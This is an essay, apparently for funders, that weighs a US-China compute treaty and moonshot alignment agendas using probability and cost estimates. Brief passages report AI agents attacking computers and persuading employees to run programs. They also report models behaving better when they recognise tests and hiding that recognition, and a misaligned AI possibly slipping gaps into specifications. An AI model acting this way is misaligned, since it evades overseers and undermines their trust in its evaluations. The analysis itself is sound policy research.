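The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still run existing models but could not train them much further.

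Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, where they would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations.

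The draft also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to train one model across many small sites. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of.

Enforcement begins with sanctions and can escalate to sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. A member may leave after 12 months' notice, but must first surrender or disable its large clusters. It is hard to see what would make the United States or China comply with that requirement.

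The inspection rules also have a serious weakness. The council that runs the treaty starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site. Either could therefore block a search of its own territory, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own satellites and spies.

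### What inspectors could find

Ideally a treaty would limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them. A treaty can limit compute instead, because inspectors can count it. Compute is also easier to monitor than algorithms, which can be sent by email, because few companies make the hardware. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

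The table combines Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach the banned level with their estimates of how easily governments could find the cluster.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Increasingly hard |
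| 16 | 2 years | Hard |

Large data centres are easy to spot because they use so much power. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, substations and heat. Inspectors might still have to visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check that nobody had converted them into data centres.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, but the limit is deliberately set below the level that seemed dangerous with 2025 algorithms. A run 100 times larger than the limit would take the same cluster more than three years. The greater danger is that many hidden clusters could work together. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 50,000 of those escaped registration and worked together efficiently, they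 could finish the larger run in 23 days. This risk is the reason for the ban on research into training across scattered sites.

Checking what finished models do is harder than detecting the training of new ones. Connecting chips with slow network cables can prevent them from training a large model, but they can still run one. This restriction seemed sufficient to Scher and colleagues in August 2025, when they saw no obvious sign that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Employees of the leading companies now fear that automated AI research is close, so inspectors under a treaty signed today would have to monitor what models are used for, and nobody knows how well they could do that.

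Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. The draft cites an estimate that developing it would take two to five years, and reports no known significant progress in the year after that estimate.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose success means that within ten years a compute treaty comes into force, works, and lasts long enough to make AI safer. For illustration, assume a 15% chance that a US government wants such a treaty, a 40% chance that China agrees if it does, a 50% chance that verification is adequate if both agree, and a 50% chance that the treaty then lasts long enough. All four have to happen, so the chance of success is their product, 1.5%.

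The result is near the bottom of the 1% to 10% range from the history of arms control. The first two steps give a 6% chance of an agreement, compared with 5% to 20% historically. The last two give a 25% chance that the agreement works, compared with 20% to 50%.

A crisis could change several of these odds at once. The next table assumes a 10% chance of a severe AI accident over the ten years. Each percentage is conditional on the steps above it.

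| Step | With an accident | Without one | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States wants a treaty | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| China agrees | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Verification is adequate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The treaty lasts long enough | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 10.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The overall chance is still 1.5%, but 70% of it now comes from the futures with an accident. Someone who ignored the connection would use China's average chance of being willing across all futures, which is 25%, instead of 40%, and would underestimate the overall chance as 0.9%.

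A crisis might also make a treaty less likely, because agreement would be harder if each government blamed the other for the accident. A treaty written in a hurry might also have weak inspections. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 changed what chief executives said but not what President Trump did, so an accident would probably have to be much worse to have the effect in the table.

### When restraint is a stag hunt

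The 40% for China depends on how each government sees the race. In Carlsmith's two-country game, the risk of extinction was 50% if one's own country won the race, 60% if the rival did and 10% if neither rushed. A government's best choice also depends on how much it values each future in which people survive.

Suppose a government values a future that it leads at 100, a future that its rival leads at 50, and extinction at zero. If neither rushes, the future is a compromise worth 75. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The middle column below shows the expected values. The right-hand column shows them if the government instead values a future led by its rival at 5, which makes the compromise worth 52.5.

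| Who rushes | Rival's future worth 50 | Rival's future worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| Only this country | 50 | 50 |
| Both countries | 35 | 26 |
| Only the rival | 20 | 2 |

The middle column is a stag hunt, in which a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (67.5 against 50) and to rush if its rival rushes (35 against 20). The right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when a government values its rival's future below about 11, which means regarding the rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction.

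Even then, the temptation to cheat is small. Rushing alone gains less than 3 points over mutual restraint, and it loses 24 if the rival notices in time and joins the race. A 12% chance of early detection is enough to remove the temptation. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect to deter a government that believes the risks are this high.

A government that doubts the danger is a bigger obstacle. Suppose it puts the risk of extinction at 10% whatever anyone does, and values its own future at 100 and its rival's at 50. Rushing alone is then worth 90 to it, while mutual restraint and a race are both worth 67.5, so it gains nothing from a treaty. Such a government would have to see evidence about the risk before it had a reason to bargain.

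In the stag hunt, calling a treaty impossible can help make it impossible, because each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the values in the middle column, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above 46%. If both governments put that chance at 60%, both hold back. If officials on each side then spend years insisting that the other will never agree, and the estimate falls to 30%, both rush, even though the risks and the two countries' values haven't changed.

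A president's statement about a treaty's chances can change a rival's expectations, while a sceptical analyst's essay probably can't. False confidence is also dangerous, because in the game a country that holds back while its rival rushes gets a payoff of 20 instead of 35. The game is therefore a reason to build grounds for trust, such as inspections, rather than to exaggerate a treaty's chances.

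### How far diplomacy has come

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks just before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would next meet by November but that it was unclear which incidents would count.

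On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

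Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement in principle, but this account fits poorly with Trump's public position and deserves little weight without published terms. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

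None of these announcements limits what either country may train. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty in which governments first make joint declarations, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but neither government has promised to warn the other of large training runs.

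These steps should raise the estimated odds only a little, because talks demand little of either government and China, which is behind, has an extra reason to favour limits. The channel could still be valuable in itself, since after an accident it might stop one government from mistaking the other's failure for an attack. But American willingness is the least likely of the conditions for a treaty, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen did not make it more likely.

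### How long a treaty could hold

Even a treaty that both countries obey may not stay effective for long, because better algorithms need less compute. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a treaty freezes the leading developers while a secret project carries on, the project catches up with them after:

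Months to catch up = halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ project's compute)

A project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6, or about 53 months.

The estimate is uncertain and becoming dated. Its range is 5 to 14 months per halving, so a project with a tenth of the compute could take from 17 to 47 months. AI systems that help with research could shorten the halving time, and at four months per halving the project would need only 13 months. A treaty would lengthen the halving time by leaving fewer researchers in the field and fewer chips for their experiments.

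Treaty members could lower the limits as efficiency improves, but not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft bans research to avoid this, but a few people with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre. The surveillance needed to find them would itself risk tyranny.

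The inspections could also shorten the treaty's life. Inspectors from a rival country might need to see how a new system works before approving it as safe. Carlsmith expects that any secrets they passed on would speed up their own country's hidden projects.

He concludes that a compute-based treaty could probably hold for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful that it could hold for decades. Scher and colleagues want to be ready for a halt that lasts decades. If "long enough" means 20 years, and the chance of lasting that long is 10% instead of 50%, the combined probability falls from 1.5% to 0.3%. A funder should therefore plan for a treaty that lasts two to five years, which makes it important to have alignment research ready for that period.

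A short treaty would also remove less risk than the 8 points in the worked example. If each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by 3 points, as in the estimate for a conditional pause, 27 months would remove about 6.5 points after subtracting other existential risks. If research removes only a twentieth of a 20% risk each year, 27 months would remove about 2 points. The $20 million campaign, which adds 0.3 points to the agreement's chance, would lower the risk by 2.0 basis points in the first case and 0.6 in the second, compared with 2.0 for the alternative.

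### What to prepare before anyone wants it

In the example, most of the treaty's chance of success comes after an accident, when governments would have little time. That makes preparation attractive, but early work may not help treaty texts and verification tools equally.

Governments already have draft treaties to start from. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft for a worldwide moratorium, and the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is far more detailed. Diplomats could adapt either within weeks, so another complete draft would add little. It makes more sense to pay a few specialists to keep one text up to date and fix its weaknesses, such as the veto over inspections. The thresholds in the 2025 draft need the most attention because they were chosen for the algorithms of mid-2025.

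Nobody could develop verification tools in a few weeks. Suppose a research programme would raise the chance of adequate verification from 50% to 70%, and so raise the treaty's chance of success from 1.5% to 2.1%. If the treaty would remove 6.5 percentage points of risk, the programme would reduce expected risk by 3.9 basis points, and a $20 million grant would match the alternative by achieving about half of that improvement. If the treaty would remove only 2 points, the programme would reduce expected risk by 1.2 basis points, and the grant would do less than the alternative even if it achieved the whole improvement.

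On these figures, verification tools are a better investment than campaigning for an immediate treaty. The calculation also leaves out two of their advantages. They could help enforce export controls or a conditional pause in US law, so they may be useful even if no treaty is ever signed. They could also make governments more willing to sign, by giving each a better reason to believe that the other will comply.

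A funder could begin with a trial at a working data centre. One team would secretly mix banned training with permitted work while another tried to detect it, and independent observers would record how many of the operator's secrets the inspectors learned. An inspection method that caught most of the cheating but exposed the operator's algorithms would not be ready for a treaty, because a rival that was ahead would give away its lead by agreeing to it.

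## Judging moonshot alignment agendas

A treaty that held for two to five years would be worth far more if alignment researchers could get a decisive result in that time. Four programmes have aimed for a result that would remove most of the danger from AI, but the best-known backers of three have since changed course.

### Mathematical guarantees

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Under the original plan, an AI system could run something like a power grid only after passing a mathematical check. Engineers would write a model of how the grid behaves and a formal specification of acceptable behaviour. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification in the modelled grid. A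 small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it.

This could remove most of the danger only if the model matches the real world, the specification captures what people care about, and developers agree to deploy powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper". The programme's director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme's home page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that fast progress disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

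The programme may well succeed at its new goal, but for someone who backed the original plan, that would be a partial success. A firewall backed by a proof would protect power stations from hackers, including AI agents, without making the agents themselves safer. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one check could ever be enough. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), has extended Kurt Gödel's incompleteness reasoning to AI and takes the result to support continuous monitoring and updating.

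### A theory of rational agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff later drafted the compute treaty, spent years on the more basic question of what it would mean for a machine with limited computing power to reason and choose well, including about itself and the machines it builds. An answer might let engineers state precisely what an AI system is trying to do and keep its aims fixed as it becomes more capable. Its 2016 paper on logical induction gave a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, but the method is far too slow to use.

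The agenda works only if such a theory exists, people can find it in time, and it applies to the neural networks that companies actually train. In 2020, MIRI announced that research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024, it judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and put policy and public communication first. A few researchers continue the work elsewhere. ARIA funded one related project, Vanessa Kosoy's work on the learning theory of agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists it as closed, which may mean only that its contract ended.

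### Complete explanation of neural networks

Developers can see every number inside a neural network but mostly don't know what the numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. In its most ambitious form, it would turn a network into something like readable source code, so that inspectors could look for deception directly, including kinds that no test had provoked. For this to work, the network must divide into parts that people can understand, and the explanation must not leave out anything dangerous.

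Google DeepMind's team gave up that goal in December 2025 and explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to untangle the signals inside a model. The team measured progress by how closely the untangled version reproduced the original signals. The scores improved, but nobody could say what score would be good enough. The team learned more from a practical test. It had predicted that a detector built from the untangled signals would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

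Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a shift from trying to fully understand networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The technical case for fully explaining neural networks may have improved in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so he has an interest in the field's prospects.

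Even if his figures hold up, the explanation is incomplete. In a network with a million neurons, 3% is 30,000, and knowing what each neuron does doesn't show how they combine to produce a decision. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admires the work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their private models. The essay also points out that the field was founded partly to predict harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. A label that fits a neuron's response to familiar text may not predict what the neuron does in situations unlike those in the data.

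### Enhancing human intelligence

In the fourth programme, which Carlsmith describes, enhanced researchers take over the work on alignment. It can succeed only if the enhancement method works, the researchers have enough time to do the work, and greater intelligence can solve the problem.

Time is the worst obstacle to enhancing human intelligence. Companies already offer to screen embryos for genes associated with intelligence, but the gains are small. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic data then available. Larger gains would need techniques that aren't ready, such as safely editing many genes at once. Even then, a child conceived in 2027 wouldn't turn 25 until about 2052. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody has shown that a drug,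 gene therapy or brain implant can greatly improve a healthy adult's reasoning.

Embryo selection or editing therefore depends on a pause that lasts decades. In the earlier example, the chance of a working 20-year compute treaty was 0.3%. If enhancement had a 30% chance of working in time, and the enhanced researchers had a 50% chance of solving alignment, the whole plan would have about a 0.05% chance of success. A method for enhancing adults would raise that figure far more than a better method for embryos would, because it would need a much shorter pause.

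### What the changes of course show

Lindsey's stated reasons mostly concern other work Anthropic's team could be doing. Leading models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read their output catch less. Real incidents also need investigating, and partial tools can already help. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour appeared to fall to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the network.

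Newer tools translate a model's internal state into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

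Anthropic's decision is therefore strong evidence that its team had found a better use for its time, and weaker evidence that full explanation will fail. An outside group without access to unreleased models has fewer urgent alternatives, so it could reasonably continue. But every team might reason the same way, leaving nobody to pursue full explanation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that work judged by short-term results will crowd out work that produces understanding, and that a model describing another model's thoughts may invent them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing and cites progress toward simpler, more faithful accounts of how networks work.

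MIRI's decision was based more directly on the odds of success. An organisation's admission that its main work will probably fail is credible because it is embarrassing. How much it should lower a funder's estimate depends on how visible progress would have been if the agenda were sound. Suppose the funder gave the agenda a 10% chance of being sound, and a sound agenda would have had a 50% chance of showing clear progress within ten years. After ten years without any, the chance falls to about 5%. This roughly halves a grant's expected value but does not reduce it to zero. MIRI also moved to political work, which was itself unlikely to succeed, so its choice makes sense only for someone who thinks political work has the better chance.

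One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that most of the field no longer aims at something that could solve alignment, and that newcomers may give up on that goal without knowing what it was. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which could greatly reduce the risk without solving the whole problem. This reply is convincing if each new generation of AI gives people a chance to correct their mistakes, but much less so if they can't recover from the first serious failure.

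ARIA stopped part of its programme for a different reason. It had planned a competition to fund a team to develop AI that could produce the models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon anyway. The work had become more likely to succeed, but much less likely to depend on ARIA's funding. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple hadn't realised that stopping so late was possible until a colleague suggested it, which is a good argument for writing the option into a grant from the start.

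### Cheap proofs and the missing specification

Estimates from 2024 or earlier of these programmes' chances assumed that mathematical work was slow and skilled mathematicians were scarce. That assumption no longer holds, because AI now proves major open theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

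Software proofs now take less human work too. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

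Those libraries were unusually easy to specify because their developers had already written tests that run the software on random inputs. The project converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then had to prove that the program wouldn't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Everyone agrees on what a crash is, but there is no comparable test for whether an AI system is manipulating its user.

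A narrower property is that an AI agent never uses a computer it wasn't given. Guaranteeing this for OpenAI's agents would have prevented the July attack. But if an agent persuades an employee to run a program for it, it's unclear whether the agent has used the employee's computer, and a specification that forbids this might also forbid sending the employee ordinary advice. A proof checker can confirm that the agent obeys the rule as written, but not that the rule is the one people wanted.

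Writing from a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the same things. AI can help by proposing definitions and searching for cases where they fail, and people can review a short specification much more easily than a long proof. But a misaligned AI drafting the specification might leave a gap that reviewers miss. MIRI's kind of theory was partly an attempt to supply the missing definitions. Easier proofs help it less than they help ARIA, because researchers on agent theory are often still looking for an exact statement of their problem, which a famous open problem already has.

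Suppose a programme to guarantee the property about computers has a 30% chance of finding a correct specification. If it finds one, human mathematicians alone would have a 2% chance of proving that a realistic agent meets it. If they succeeded, there would be a 15% chance that a leading developer adopted the method in time. The overall chance of success is 0.09%. If AI raises the chance of a proof to 20%, the overall chance rises tenfold, to 0.9%. But even if a proof were certain, the overall chance could not exceed 4.5% without better specifications or better prospects of adoption. Faster AI progress may also leave less time for adoption. If it halves the chance of adoption, the 0.9% falls to 0.45%.

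### What ambitious research achieves elsewhere

The best evidence on long-horizon funding comes from the life sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who depended mainly on the US National Institutes of Health. Howard Hughes gives its scientists years of freedom and tolerates early failure, while NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more fixed goals. The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The institute picks its scientists for their promise, and statistical matching may not fully correct for that.

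Drug development has a clearer success rate. A 2021 report by the trade group BIO, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, found that drug programmes entering human trials in the previous decade had a 7.9% chance of approval in the United States. About 52% passed the first phase, 29% the second and 58% the third, and regulators approved 91% of those that passed all three. Most programmes that reached the second phase failed there, usually before the most expensive trials. A moonshot alignment agenda probably has lower odds of success than a drug, because a drug company starts with a specific compound and an agreed way to test whether it works.

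ARIA and ARPA-E are both modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Goldstein and colleagues (2020) followed 25 clean-energy start-ups funded by ARPA-E. These companies patented much more than similar ones, but they did not do significantly better as businesses than other clean-energy start-ups. This suggests that even if research on a gatekeeper succeeded, getting it adopted would be a separate problem.

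### How these bets differ from political ones

A failed research programme often leaves something that others can use. Google DeepMind's team found sparse autoencoders disappointing as a route to full explanation but still considers them useful for discovering things it wasn't looking for. ARIA is making its tools open source, so they will remain available after the programme ends. By contrast, a draft left by a failed treaty campaign is useful only if governments later want a treaty.

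Researchers can also test an idea in stages. They can try a specification on a small agent next month, whereas a campaign for a treaty may wait years to learn whether a government will sign. Few people have to agree before the research begins, while one hostile president can block a treaty. ARIA, for example, changed direction after a few conversations.

These advantages shrink as a project nears deployment. Developers must adopt a safety method before it protects anyone, and enhancing human intelligence would be controversial from the start. Useful results can also advance AI capabilities. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their next models on ARIA's verification problems, which he considers good for both sides. A funder who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count some of that as harm. A proof that a system meets the wrong specification could also backfire by creating false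 assurance.

### A staged decision

Suppose a funder has $20 million for the programme on unauthorised computer use, and its full success would make existential risk 2 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. Assume that the programme's reusable results and possible harms cancel out. With a 0.9% chance of success, it would reduce risk by an expected 1.8 basis points, compared with 2.0 for the best alternative. A funder who had to commit all the money at once should turn it down.

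The funder could instead release the money in three stages:

| Stage | Cost | Condition for passing | Chance of passing | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $2 million | Paid experts can't find plainly unauthorised behaviour that the definition allows, or ordinary work that it forbids | 30% | $2.0 million |
| Proof | $6 million | A checked proof covers an agent on a realistic network | 20% | $1.8 million |
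| Adoption | $12 million | A leading developer uses the method on a released system | 15% | $0.7 million |

The chance of success is still 0.9%, but the funder now expects to spend only about $4.5 million on the programme. The other $15.5 million goes to the alternative, where it is worth about 1.5 basis points. The total is 3.3 basis points, so in this example the staged grant is better than putting everything into the alternative. Without cheap proofs, if the chance of a proof were still the 2% that human mathematicians offered, the same staged grant would be worth only 1.8 basis points, and the alternative would be better.

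The advantage depends on the early tests being hard to pass. If even hopeless programmes passed the first two stages, the funder would spend all $20 million and be back at 1.8 basis points. The experts who attack the specification should therefore be independent of the researchers who wrote it, and the funder should pay them more for each flaw they find.

Stages can also be too short. The Howard Hughes scientists did well partly because one early failure didn't end their funding. The first stage might last 18 months and allow one complete change of approach. But if waiting leaves the programme only an even chance of finishing before the decisive AI systems arrive, its own contribution falls to 0.9 basis points and the total to about 2.4. The staged grant then beats the alternative only if the money held back loses less than about 29% of its value during the wait.
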